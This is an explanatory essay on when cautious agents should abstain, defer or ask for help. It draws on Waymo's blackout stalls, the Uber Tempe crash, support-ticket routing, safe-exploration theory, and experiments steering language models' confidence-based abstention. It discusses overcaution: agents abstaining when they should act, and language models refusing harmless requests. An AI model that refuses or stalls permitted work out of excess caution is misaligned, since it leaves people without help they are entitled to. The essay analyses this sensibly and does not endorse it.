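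The backlog also affected people outside the cars. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative told the commission stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo also acknowledged slower answers on its hotline for emergency workers, who would have needed it to get a stalled car moved. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety specialist, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault.

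A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly such a system can become overloaded. Suppose 300 cars each ask one question per hour of driving, and eight remote workers can together answer 480 questions an hour, more than enough to keep up. If a power cut makes each car ask after every ten minutes of driving, the workers can still answer only at that rate, so each car gets an answer every 37.5 minutes on average. It drives for ten of those minutes and waits for the other 27.5, which means about 220 of the 300 cars are stopped at any moment.

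In this situation, the disruption a question causes is no longer fixed. It includes the car's wait, the traffic behind it and the extra delay for everyone else in the queue. A question worth asking at 4 p.m. may not be worth asking at 6 p.m., even if the car's confidence is no higher. But setting the cars to ask less often just because the queue is long would be risky, since the streets may have become more dangerous and caused the long queue.

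One answer can often settle many requests that have the same cause. For example, a person who knows that the power is out across a district can answer the same question for hundreds of cars. Waymo has since introduced a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars that context and reduces the number of requests. It has also added an alert for sudden rises in questions about dark traffic lights, so that its staff can respond sooner.

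Waymo says it adopted the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. A test with a few cars, or with many cars on an ordinary day, wouldn't have revealed the problem. A designer has to test how the whole fleet behaves when one event makes many cars uncertain at once, and decide what a car should do if nobody answers its request for confirmation. A car that pulls over to wait delays its passengers, but one that waits in a junction may block an ambulance.

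## What does caution cost when perception is reliable?

An agent whose labels are nearly always right gains little from doubting them. If its confidence is calibrated and its threshold is at the break-even level, caution does no harm on average, because the agent abstains only when acting would be worse. With a higher threshold, it also abstains in cases where it should have acted.

### Thresholds that are free and thresholds that aren't

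Suppose again that the penalty is 1 for abstaining and 5 for an error, so the break-even confidence is 80%. An agent has 1,000 cases, 900 at 99% confidence and 100 at 85%, and its confidence is calibrated. With a threshold of 80%, it acts on every label and makes 9 errors in the larger group and 15 in the smaller one, for a total penalty of 120. With a threshold of 95%, it abstains on the smaller group. Avoiding those 15 errors lowers the penalty by 75, but the 100 abstentions add 100, so the total rises to 145.

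Suppose that 700 labels each have a 99% chance of being right and 300 have a 60% chance. Acting on every label leads to 127 errors and costs 635. With the 80% threshold, the agent abstains on the 300 doubtful cases and the total cost falls to 335. Those abstentions are worthwhile even though 180 of the 300 labels were right, because acting on a 60% case costs 2 on average and abstaining costs 1.

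The agent's average accuracy is 97.6% in the first example and 87.3% in the second, so abstaining might seem useful whenever accuracy is low. The table adds two more sets of cases with the same averages.

| 1,000 cases | Average accuracy | Act on every label | 80% threshold | 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 at 99%, 100 at 85% | 97.6% | 120 | 120 | 145 |
| 960 at about 99.6%, 40 at 50% | 97.6% | 120 | 60 | 60 |
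| 700 at 99%, 300 at 60% | 87.3% | 635 | 335 | 335 |
| All at 87.3% | 87.3% | 635 | 635 | 1,000 |

The gain from abstaining depends on how many cases are below the break-even level, and how far below it they are. For a case with confidence p, abstaining saves

(1 − p) × 5 − 1

The expected benefit of abstaining is 1.5 at 50% confidence, zero at 80% and −0.95 at 99%. An agent with reliable perception therefore has few cases where abstaining helps and many where it does harm. In the first row, a threshold of 99.9% would make the agent abstain on everything and raise the cost from 120 to 1,000. This is consistent with Szczecina's simulated foragers surviving about equally long under all three rules when there was little noise.

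Sayin and colleagues argue that accuracy is a poor way to choose between models that can abstain, because it implicitly sets the penalty for errors to zero. A right answer scores one point and a wrong answer scores none. If an abstention also scores none, a model loses nothing by guessing, so it never has a reason to abstain.

### Sorting requests for technical help

In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, Gupta (2026) compared these policies on 47,837 requests to a technical support desk. Each request belongs to one of eight categories, such as hardware, storage or HR support. For illustration, Gupta set the cost at 0 for sending a request to the right team, 1 for having a person sort it, and 5 for sending it to the wrong team.

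The main classifier is a logistic regression on the words and word pairs in a request. Gupta trained it on 70% of the requests, used 10% to choose among five thresholds, and tested it on the remaining 9,567.

| Policy | Requests sent automatically | Share of those sent correctly | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything automatically | 100% | 84.7% | 0.763 |
| 50% threshold | 81.0% | 92.1% | 0.510 |
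| 60% threshold | 70.5% | 95.0% | 0.472 |
| 70% threshold | 60.1% | 96.8% | 0.494 |
| 80% threshold | 48.7% | 98.2% | 0.556 |
| 90% threshold | 33.7% | 99.4% | 0.673 |
| Leave everything to a person | 0% | – | 1.000 |

The 60% threshold, which had also done best on the held-out data, cut the cost by 38%. It is well below the 80% that the costs imply because the classifier's confidence was too low. The table implies that requests with a confidence between 60% and 70% went to the right team about 85% of the time, so the classifier should have handled them, but that those between 50% and 60% did so only about 73% of the time. If an operator had taken the confidence figures at face value and set the threshold at 80%, the cost would still have been lower than if everything were sent automatically, but 18% higher than at 60%.

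Gupta repeated the test with three other trained classifiers, and their best thresholds ranged from 60% to 90%. The most accurate of the four was DistilBERT, a small language model that Gupta trained on the same requests, and its best threshold was 90%. Costs fell by 35% to 38% for all four classifiers, but the more accurate ones saved less per request (0.22 for DistilBERT, compared with 0.34 for the least accurate).

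Gupta also varied the costs for the logistic regression, from 0.5 to 2 for human sorting and from 2 to 20 for sending a request to the wrong team. A threshold did better than both simple policies in 14 of the 16 combinations. Sending everything automatically did best when human sorting and a wrong team both cost 2, since an error was then no worse than asking a person. It also did best, by just 0.2%, when human sorting cost 1.5 and a wrong team cost 2, because the break-even confidence was then only 25% and hardly any requests were worth handing to a person.

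Gupta gave four untrained language models the names of the categories, with and without sample requests, and adjusted their confidence to match their accuracy on held-out data. The best of these eight set-ups was right on 48% of the 1,000 test requests, compared with 88% for DistilBERT. At the break-even threshold of 80%, seven of the eight handed every request to a person. The other handled 19 requests itself and got them all right, which reduced the average cost from 1 to 0.981. If it had handled every request, the average cost would have been about 2.6.

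The language models were at a disadvantage because they were given at most 24 sample requests and no definitions of vague categories such as "miscellaneous", while the classifiers were trained on more than 33,000 examples. All four language models were also small or inexpensive. The result is therefore a reason not to use these set-ups for this job, but it is not evidence about language models in general.

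Gupta assumes that people always send a request to the right team. If they misrouted 10% of requests, handing a request to a person would cost 1.5 instead of 1, and the break-even confidence would fall from 80% to 70%. An operator who ignored human error would therefore be too cautious, even with a perfectly calibrated classifier.

### A delay meant to prevent false alarms

In driving, both kinds of error can be dangerous. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

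| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
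| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from what objects of that class usually do. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally continue along the lane. But each time the classification changed, the software discarded the woman's past positions and treated her as a new object, so it lost the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. That evidence was useful however she was classified.

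The software was trusting its latest label. Several changes of label within four seconds were a sign that it didn't know what it was looking at, but they didn't make the car slow down. (It did slow slightly near the end, for a turn it had already planned.)

The software finally recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber's engineers had programmed it to delay braking for one second whenever a hazard seemed to require an emergency stop. They were worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay was meant to let the software check the hazard again or the human operator take over.

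This rule combined checking with deferral, and both parts had a dangerous default. The car kept going while the software checked, and the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. When the delay ended, the software calculated that its maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision. Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

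A rough calculation suggests that the delay mattered less than the wrong predictions before it. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. If the car had started braking within those limits 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. But at 2.5 seconds before impact, it was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres. To start braking then, the system only had to predict that something was about to enter its lane.

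The NTSB accepted that briefly holding back an action can be technically reasonable in software that still makes mistakes, but it criticised Uber for having too few other safeguards. Uber had recently reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Volvo's standard emergency braking system was also off during automated driving, because its radar could interfere with Uber's and the brakes couldn't prioritise between two sets of commands. In a simulation that assumed ideal sensors, Volvo found that its system would have avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

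After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed harder braking to begin sooner, and made the software keep an object's past positions when its label changed. Uber reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, compared with up to 45 mph before. The result therefore doesn't show that the delay was unnecessary at higher speeds.

### Braking for nothing

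The engineers' worry about false alarms was reasonable, because a car that brakes for no reason can surprise the driver behind. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has investigated several models for such braking.

NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers 695,000 Tesla cars from 2021 and 2022. Drivers using cruise control or more advanced automation complained that the car suddenly slowed by 10 to 20 mph at motorway speeds with nothing ahead. Many mentioned sunny conditions with shadows on the road. NHTSA received 1,182 complaints and Tesla reported more than 25,000, but NHTSA identified no collisions. It closed the investigation in June 2026, citing a "low demonstrated hazard", but said it had not concluded that the cars were free of defects.

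The reports about Honda's emergency braking are more worrying. NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints of needless braking in CR-V and Accord cars when it stepped up its investigation in 2024. Drivers alleged a crash in 31 of these complaints and an injury in 50. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* lists 475 reports for the Honda Insight and Passport, with three crashes and eight injuries. These are drivers' allegations, and drivers may be more likely to complain if they have crashed.

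The difference between the Tesla and Honda reports may be partly due to how hard the cars braked. The Tesla investigation excluded emergency braking, and NHTSA found that the slowdowns didn't bring the following car close enough to cause a collision. A false alarm does much less harm when the car slows gently than when it brakes as hard as it can, so a designer can allow mild braking at a much lower confidence.

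The Tempe crash shows how useful a mild response could be. With 3.9 seconds to go, the car was about 74 metres from the point of impact, and the classifier had already changed its label twice. If the car had begun braking gently then, at 2 metres per second squared, it would have arrived about a second later, at roughly 23 mph instead of 39. At a normal walking pace, the woman would have been more than a metre further across the road. This calculation relies on hindsight, and a car that slowed whenever a label changed might also slow for plastic bags and bushes. Its designers would have to measure how often that happened before adopting the rule.

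### When people stop believing the alarm

False alarms also do harm later if they teach people to ignore real ones. Suppose a driver knows nothing about a new warning and considers every level of reliability from 0% to 100% equally likely. By Bayes' rule, after n false alarms in a row, the chance that the next alarm is real is

1 ÷ (n + 2)

The chance that the next warning signals real danger is 20% after three false alarms and about 8% after ten. If ignoring a real danger is 20 times as bad as braking for nothing, the driver should respond only when the chance of danger is above 1 ÷ 21, or about 4.8%. After 20 false alarms in a row, the chance is 4.5%, so the driver should start to ignore the warning. Real drivers don't do this calculation, but it shows that ignoring an unreliable alarm needn't be careless, because it can follow from applying a threshold rule to another system's classifications.

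The usual formula for a threshold leaves out this later harm because it treats the harm from each false alarm as fixed. Suppose a sensitive warning system detects 99% of dangers but sounds so often that drivers respond to only half of its alarms. If they ignore real and false alarms equally often, the system prevents harm in about 50% of dangers. A less sensitive system that detects 90% of dangers and gets a response 80% of the time prevents harm in 72%. People may similarly lose patience with a language model that refuses harmless requests.

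The Tesla complaints provide limited evidence of how people react. Drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, which was sensible when the road was clear but would be a dangerous habit if the car later braked for a real obstacle. Incidents recorded by NHTSA fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025, after Tesla changed its software in 2022. The changes may well have helped, but complaints would also fall if drivers got used to the braking or stopped using cruise control. The investigation's published summary doesn't separate these explanations. According to the summary, complaints had also coincided with publicity about the problem, so they are an imperfect measure of how often the cars braked.

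Uber's one-second delay is a clearer example of distrust, although the people who distrusted the alarm were the engineers who built it.

Someone who can't adjust a warning may switch it off altogether. Suppose a braking system causes 12 false alarms a year, each doing the driver 1 unit of harm, and once in a hundred years prevents a crash that would do 500 units. On average, the system does the driver 12 units of harm a year and prevents 5, so switching it off makes sense. With a stricter threshold, it might cause two false alarms a year and prevent 80% as many crashes. It would then do 2 units of harm a year and prevent 4, so the driver would have a reason to keep it on. But if the crash would mainly injure a pedestrian, the driver might switch off even the better system, because the driver would put up with the false alarms while someone else got most of the protection.

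## Does caution stop an agent from learning?

A lender that rejects an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid the loan, so it can't tell whether it avoided a default or turned away a good customer. This is one-sided feedback, in which an agent sees the outcome only when it acts. An agent that abstains once can end up abstaining indefinitely, because it knows no more the next time it faces the same choice.

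### What one taste is worth

Suppose a forager finds an unfamiliar fruit that has a 50% chance of being good. A good fruit is worth 1, and a bad one makes the forager ill, which costs 10 but doesn't kill it. On average, the first taste is worth

0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5

The threshold for these payoffs is 91%, so a forager that is 50% sure and judges each encounter separately leaves the fruit alone. It is still 50% sure at the next encounter, so it leaves the fruit alone again.

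But if one taste settles the question, a forager that finds the fruit good can eat it at every later encounter. The chance of that is 50%, so the taste gains an average of 0.5 for each encounter still to come. It pays if there are more than nine. For N later encounters, the forager should taste the fruit if its confidence that the fruit is good exceeds

10 ÷ (11 + N)

Now suppose that a bad fruit kills. The forager then loses everything it would have gained in the rest of its life. If its other food is worth 10 between one encounter with the fruit and the next, the required confidence becomes

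10 × N ÷ (11 × N + 1)

| Later encounters | Confidence needed if a bad fruit costs 10 | Confidence needed if a bad fruit kills |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 83% |
| 9 | 50% | 90% |
| 100 | 9% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 91% |

A long future makes a survivable experiment more attractive because the forager has more time to use what it learns. When the experiment can be fatal, a long future also gives the forager more to lose, so it still needs high confidence before eating. If the forager can learn enough from a bite too small to kill it, the experiment becomes survivable.

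### Apple tasting

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) modeled one-sided feedback mathematically in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. At each step, a learner sees an item and accepts or rejects it. Accepting a bad item and rejecting a good one both count as mistakes. The learner finds out the right answer only if it accepts the item, whereas in the standard model of learning it always finds out.

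Suppose a learner must accept or reject each of 10,000 fruits, 100 of each of 100 kinds. If it knows that at most one kind is bad, it can accept everything until it meets a bad fruit, making at most one mistake. If it knows instead that at most one kind is good, the result depends on the feedback. With full feedback, it learns whether each fruit was good even when it rejects it, so it can reject everything until it finds that it has rejected a good fruit, again making at most one mistake. With one-sided feedback, it learns only about the fruits it accepts. It can then taste every kind once and make up to 100 mistakes, or skip some kinds and risk missing 100 good fruits.

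The number 100 is the square root of 10,000, and a simple argument shows why square roots are common in this model. Take a learner that would make at most M mistakes with full feedback. Whenever it wants to reject an item, let it accept the item anyway with a small probability q. It then discovers a wrong rejection after about 1 ÷ q such errors on average. Over T items, the extra mistakes add up to at most about

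M ÷ q + q × T

The total is smallest when q is √(M ÷ T), where it equals 2 × √(M × T). With M = 1 and 10,000 items, the learner should accept 1% of the items it would otherwise reject, and it makes about 200 extra mistakes at worst.

Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, prove that when one of the rules the learner considers is exactly right, the lowest achievable number of mistakes over T rounds must stay constant, grow in proportion to √T, or grow in proportion to T. With full feedback, only the constant and T cases are possible. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* shows that learning doesn't require random acceptances. It gives a learner whose mistakes grow no faster than √(L × T × log T), where L, the Littlestone dimension, is the number of mistakes the best learner makes in the worst case with full feedback.

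The standard model counts a bad taste and a missed meal equally. If a bad taste is ten times as bad as a missed meal, the same argument gives a q of about 0.3% instead of 1%, so the learner should experiment less often but not stop. A rule that always abstains below a fixed threshold sets q to zero, so it may repeat a wrong rejection for as long as the items keep coming.

### The hot stove effect

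An agent that experiments can still come to avoid something good after a run of bad luck. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as information restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too.

Say that a bush has sweet berries on 70% of visits, worth 1, and sour berries on the other 30%, worth −1. A visit is worth 0.4 on average. A group of foragers visit the bush until their total falls below zero, and then never return. Let r be the chance that a forager's total ever falls one unit below where it started. This happens at once with probability 0.3. After a sweet visit, the total has to fall by one unit twice, so

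r = 0.3 + 0.7 × r²

The solution is 3/7, so about 43% of the foragers eventually abandon a good bush. If the bush were bad, with sweet berries on only 30% of visits, all of them would eventually leave. The rule therefore corrects foragers who overrate a bush but not those who underrate it.

Suppose a second bush always yields 0.4, so no forager ever leaves it. All the foragers follow a rule that takes no account of risk, yet 43% of them refuse the variable bush while accepting a reliable one with the same average. An observer might conclude that they dislike risk. Denrell and March propose a similar explanation for caution that people usually attribute to personality or culture.

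The bias can arise without complete avoidance. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners that choose an option less often when they think it inferior. They gather less evidence about that option, so they correct their pessimism more slowly.

Caution doesn't stop an agent from learning if the agent can get evidence that doesn't depend on its own choices. A forager who avoids a bush can watch others eat from it. If a diagnostic program starts handing blurred scans to a doctor after a bad first week, someone can still record what the program would have answered and compare it with the eventual diagnosis.

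### Recognising a thing and knowing how to respond

In *Learning to avoid aposematic prey*, Lynn (2005) considers predators that meet aposematic prey, whose conspicuous colours warn that they taste bad. Lynn separates a predator's uncertainty about what the prey looks like from its uncertainty about whether prey with that appearance is good to eat. For example, a bird can see clearly that an insect is bright red and still not know whether red insects are good to eat.

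In signal detection theory, the curves for two kinds of prey usually overlap because the prey look alike. Lynn instead uses the overlap to represent an inexperienced predator's doubt about how to respond, even if it can tell the two kinds apart. The curves narrow with experience. A second look can help a bird identify an insect, but the bird can't learn from it how the insect tastes. A checking rule that only adds more observations would therefore not reduce this kind of doubt.

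Lynn uses the idea to explain why birds in three experiments with artificial prey attacked more of the bad-tasting kind when it was common. This was a puzzle because the usual learning theories assumed that a bird needs a fixed number of unpleasant meals, say ten, to learn to avoid a kind of prey. If birds forget, they need more when the prey is rare.

The table shows Lynn's model solved for 200 prey. A correct attack gains 1, a wrong one loses 1, and the averages of the two curves are two standard deviations apart.

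| Share of prey that taste bad | Chance of attacking a bad one | Bad prey attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 11 |
| 25% | 33% | 16 |
| 35% | 24% | 17 |
| 50% | 16% | 16 |
| 75% | 6% | 9 |
| 90% | 2% | 3 |

When bad prey are rare, the bird can attack most things at little risk. As bad prey become more common, the bird grows more cautious, but the total number it attacks rises at first because there are so many more of them. The experiments fit this rising part of the table. If attacks on bad prey later fell as those prey became even more common, that would be stronger evidence for the model, because the older theories don't predict a rise followed by a fall.

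Lynn's formula includes only the immediate gain or loss from each attack. But an inexperienced bird can also learn from its mistakes, so one with many meals ahead should attack more readily than the table suggests.

### Training that ignores success

An agent can also fail to learn from its own successes. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) found this problem in agents trained by trial and error to maximise conditional value at risk, the average of their worst outcomes. The usual method ran a batch of attempts, adjusted the agent to do better in the worst few per cent, and discarded the rest, including those that had gone well.

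The researchers demonstrated the problem in a simulated maze. An agent earned 16 points for reaching the target and lost 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. A short route passed through a zone where, on 20% of attempts, a guard took an average of 32 points. A longer route avoided the zone. The short route scored higher on average, but the longer one was better for an agent judged by the worst 5% of its attempts.

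Each training step used 400 attempts, and the method learned only from the worst 20. The agent sometimes took the long route in up to half of its attempts, but none of these was ever among the worst 20. In most steps, all 20 scored −32 because the agent met no guard and never reached the target. The method adjusts the agent according to how far each score is below the best of the 20. When all the scores are equal, the adjustment is zero and learning stops.

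A larger batch doesn't help. If a share β of attempts get the same lowest score and the method learns from a smaller share α, the chance of escaping within n training steps is at most

n × e^(−2 × N × (β − α)²)

where N is the number of attempts in each batch. With 400 attempts, an α of 5% and a β of 25%, the chance of escaping within a million steps is less than one in ten million. The bound gets smaller as N grows, because a larger batch is less likely to include an unusual number of successes.

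Greenberg and colleagues proposed two changes. First, training starts with all the agent's attempts and gradually narrows to the worst 5%, so that the agent first learns what success looks like. Second, the trainer makes dangerous conditions more common, for instance by placing the guard in the maze more often, and weights the results to correct for this. Neither change worked in the maze by itself. An agent trained with only the first took the short route, and one trained with only the second could not learn from its successes. With both changes, the agent learned the long route.

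In a driving simulation, the combined method reduced the average cost of the worst 1% of attempts by 28% compared with the other methods tested. It requires some control over the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator but harder on a real road. The researchers also applied it only to policy gradients, one family of training methods.

### Curiosity in a dangerous world

These remedies all depend on the agent surviving its mistakes. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show what can happen when it might not survive. They consider agents that are guaranteed, in any environment a computer program could describe, to eventually act as well as possible from whatever situation they have reached.

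Suppose an agent is guaranteed to become optimal in every possible environment, and it has tried something a thousand times without benefit. One possible environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives the maximum reward forever after the next attempt. The agent would not become optimal in that environment if it never tried again, so it must try again to meet the guarantee. The same argument applies after any number of attempts, so the agent must try every possible course of action infinitely often in every kind of situation that keeps recurring.

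If one of those actions has even a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent each time, repeating it will eventually destroy the agent, unless the agent first loses the ability to reach the danger. Cohen and colleagues call that loss incapacitation, because an advanced agent that could no longer endanger itself would probably have lost many useful abilities too.

The theorem assumes that the real environment does not offer nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent that found such a reward could safely stop exploring. The researchers note that all existing agents with the guarantee explore in this dangerous way even without that assumption.

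Oddly, the guarantee also counts an agent in a trap with no exit as optimal, because it compares the agent with the best possible behaviour from its present position. Cohen and colleagues' result is therefore a good reason to give up the guarantee, but it doesn't mean every learning agent is doomed.

An agent that maximises expected value can stop exploring when it expects to lose more than it gains from another attempt. In one of the researchers' examples, action A always gives a reward of 0.5. Action B gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that the rewards never start and a 25% chance that they start immediately. The agent discounts each later step by a further 10%. Trying B once at the start gives an average value of 0.59 per step, compared with 0.50 for never trying it. If B still gives nothing at step 100, the agent is 99% sure that it never will,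 and trying it again gives an average of at most 0.46. The agent then sticks to A and accepts a small chance of missing B's higher reward.

Cohen and colleagues also describe an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from watching. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it hands over control falls to zero. The proof assumes that the mentor's way of acting is among those the agent considers possible, and that the agent gives little weight to the very distant future. Mentee also weighs every computable environment, which no real machine could do. In the researchers' simple simulation, an agent of this kind did better than both its mentor and the agents with the stronger guarantee.

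### Asking a mentor in unfamiliar situations

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that either acts or asks a mentor what to do at each step, without needing to weigh every possible environment. Each action has some chance of causing a catastrophe, but the agent never sees these chances. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it doesn't need to try dangerous actions to learn about them.

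The main assumption is local generalisation: the mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. If two situations are a distance D apart, reusing the mentor's action from one in the other adds at most L × D to the chance of catastrophe, where L is a constant. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably need similar treatment.

This assumption isn't enough by itself. Suppose situations lie evenly along a line of length 1, divided into 10,000 sections, and each section has its own safe action that reveals nothing about the others. With L equal to 1, a wrong action has at most a one in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that asks 1,000 questions over a million steps gets no answer in at least 9,000 of the sections and has to guess there. If half its guesses are wrong, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000, even though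 the mentor would have been perfectly safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero will almost certainly cause a catastrophe given enough time.

The agent therefore also has to know that the mentor's rule belongs to a limited class, one simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting where mistakes do no lasting harm. It uses an ordinary learning method to predict the mentor's action, then checks whether the mentor has already chosen that action in a sufficiently similar situation. If so, the agent takes the predicted action; otherwise it asks the mentor.

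The learning method limits how many wrong predictions the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how much risk each one adds. If the agent makes 20 wrong predictions and each adds at most 0.1% to the risk, the total added risk is at most 2%. The agent uses a stricter standard of similarity for longer tasks, so the total added risk falls towards zero as the task gets longer.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, improve the limit on the number of questions. For a task of T steps in which n numbers describe each situation, the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks at least as fast as

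1 ÷ T^(1 ÷ (2n + 2))

The added risk shrinks at nearly the same rate. The table gives the value of this expression, which leaves out constant factors. The values therefore show how the need for help changes with n and T, but they don't predict how often a particular agent would ask.

| Numbers describing a situation | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% |
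| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

The need for help grows so quickly because the mentor's answers have to cover the space of situations. If an answer is useful within a distance of about 0.1, ten answers cover a line of length 1, but a ten-dimensional cube with sides of that length needs roughly ten billion. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so the method would need a much simpler description of each situation, in which similar situations call for similar actions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar situations is difficult.

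The 2025 paper also proves that an agent can earn nearly as much reward as its mentor when its actions permanently change what it can do next. It compares the total rewards of the agent and the mentor from the same starting point, so any reward the agent loses by falling into a trap counts against it, even if it acts as well as possible afterwards. The agent's average shortfall per step and the rate at which it asks the mentor for help both approach zero as the task gets longer.

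This doesn't contradict Cohen and colleagues, because the agent only has to match its mentor and can ask before it takes a risk. If the mentor is careless, the agent may be careless too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use such an agent when no safe mentor exists. Their proofs also depend on the mentor always answering before the agent has to act, and a busy team helping many robots may not always do that.

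Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, asks whether an agent can manage without a mentor by abstaining when an input is too unfamiliar. Plaut measures unfamiliarity by distance from a fixed point and assumes that similar inputs lead to similar results. If inputs are drawn independently from the same source, the agent's average loss compared with the best policy falls to zero over time. However, the limit on its losses grows exponentially with the number of measurements that describe each input, so the guarantee is most useful when that number is small.

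## Do language models act on their own uncertainty?

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). If it answers a multiple-choice question with a single number, the probability it gives to "2" can serve as its confidence in option 2. Methods such as conformal abstention apply an external threshold to a confidence figure from the model. A model can also abstain on its own by writing "I don't know", but it may not do so on the questions where its confidence is lowest.

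### Offering a way out

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 1,000 factual questions. Each question had one right answer and three wrong ones, ranging from plausible to absurd. For example, the options for the winner of an engineering award were two engineers, the chemist Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate".

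In the first phase, the models had to pick one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option and corrected it by temperature scaling. In the second phase, they asked the same questions again but let the models abstain. They falsely warned in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer, and added that "it's better to be safe than sorry".

| Model | Right when it had to answer | Right when it could abstain | Wrong when it could abstain | Abstained | Accuracy on the questions it answered |
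|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 41.6% | 31.2% | 27.2% | 57% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 40.1% | 16.1% | 43.8% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 69% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 13.8% | 4.2% | 82.0% | 77% |

The last column follows from the two before it. The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for Gemma and Qwen. The researchers also tried Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time.

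Models' confidence in the first phase predicted whether they abstained in the second. When GPT-4o's confidence was 10 percentage points higher, its chance of abstaining was about 12 points lower. Confidence had about ten times as strong an effect as any of the other factors considered, which were the question's difficulty, topic and wording, and how easy it was to find relevant text on Wikipedia. Models given the same warning had very different thresholds. Gemma was as likely to answer as to abstain at a confidence of about 38%, and DeepSeek at about 74%.

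The researchers also asked each model to rate its first answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. But in all four models, the ratings helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities. A model's decision to abstain therefore seems to depend on more than the probability of its answer.

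### Changing confidence from the inside

A correlation between confidence and abstention doesn't prove that one causes the other, so in the third phase the researchers tried to change Gemma's confidence directly.

Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. The researchers chose 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. Gemma strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining on 25 of them, and only slightly preferred it on the other 25. The researchers subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first, then added or subtracted the difference while Gemma answered 500 other questions. This technique is called activation steering.

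Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions without steering. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7%.

Steering could work by changing Gemma's confidence or by changing its policy, meaning how low its confidence has to be before it abstains. The researchers estimated that 67% of the effect passed through confidence and 26% through policy.

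The 67% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers measured the change in confidence by the gap between the probabilities of Gemma's best answer and the abstention option. Gemma always gave its most probable response, so it abstained exactly when the abstention option was more probable than its best answer. Anything that made abstention more probable would have counted as a change in confidence, whether or not Gemma had become less sure of its answer. The researchers clearly found something inside Gemma that controls abstention, but it is less clear that this is confidence in the ordinary sense.

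### Telling a model how sure to be

In the fourth phase, the researchers gave the models a threshold and varied it from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They prompted each model to estimate its chance of being right without writing it down, to answer if this was above the threshold, and otherwise to ask for help from a model that had all the answers.

All four models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but they weighted it differently. If a model followed the instruction exactly, 10 extra points of confidence would offset a 10-point rise in the threshold. The same 10 points offset a rise of about 10.5 points for DeepSeek, 15 for Qwen, 18 for GPT-4o and 6.6 for Gemma.

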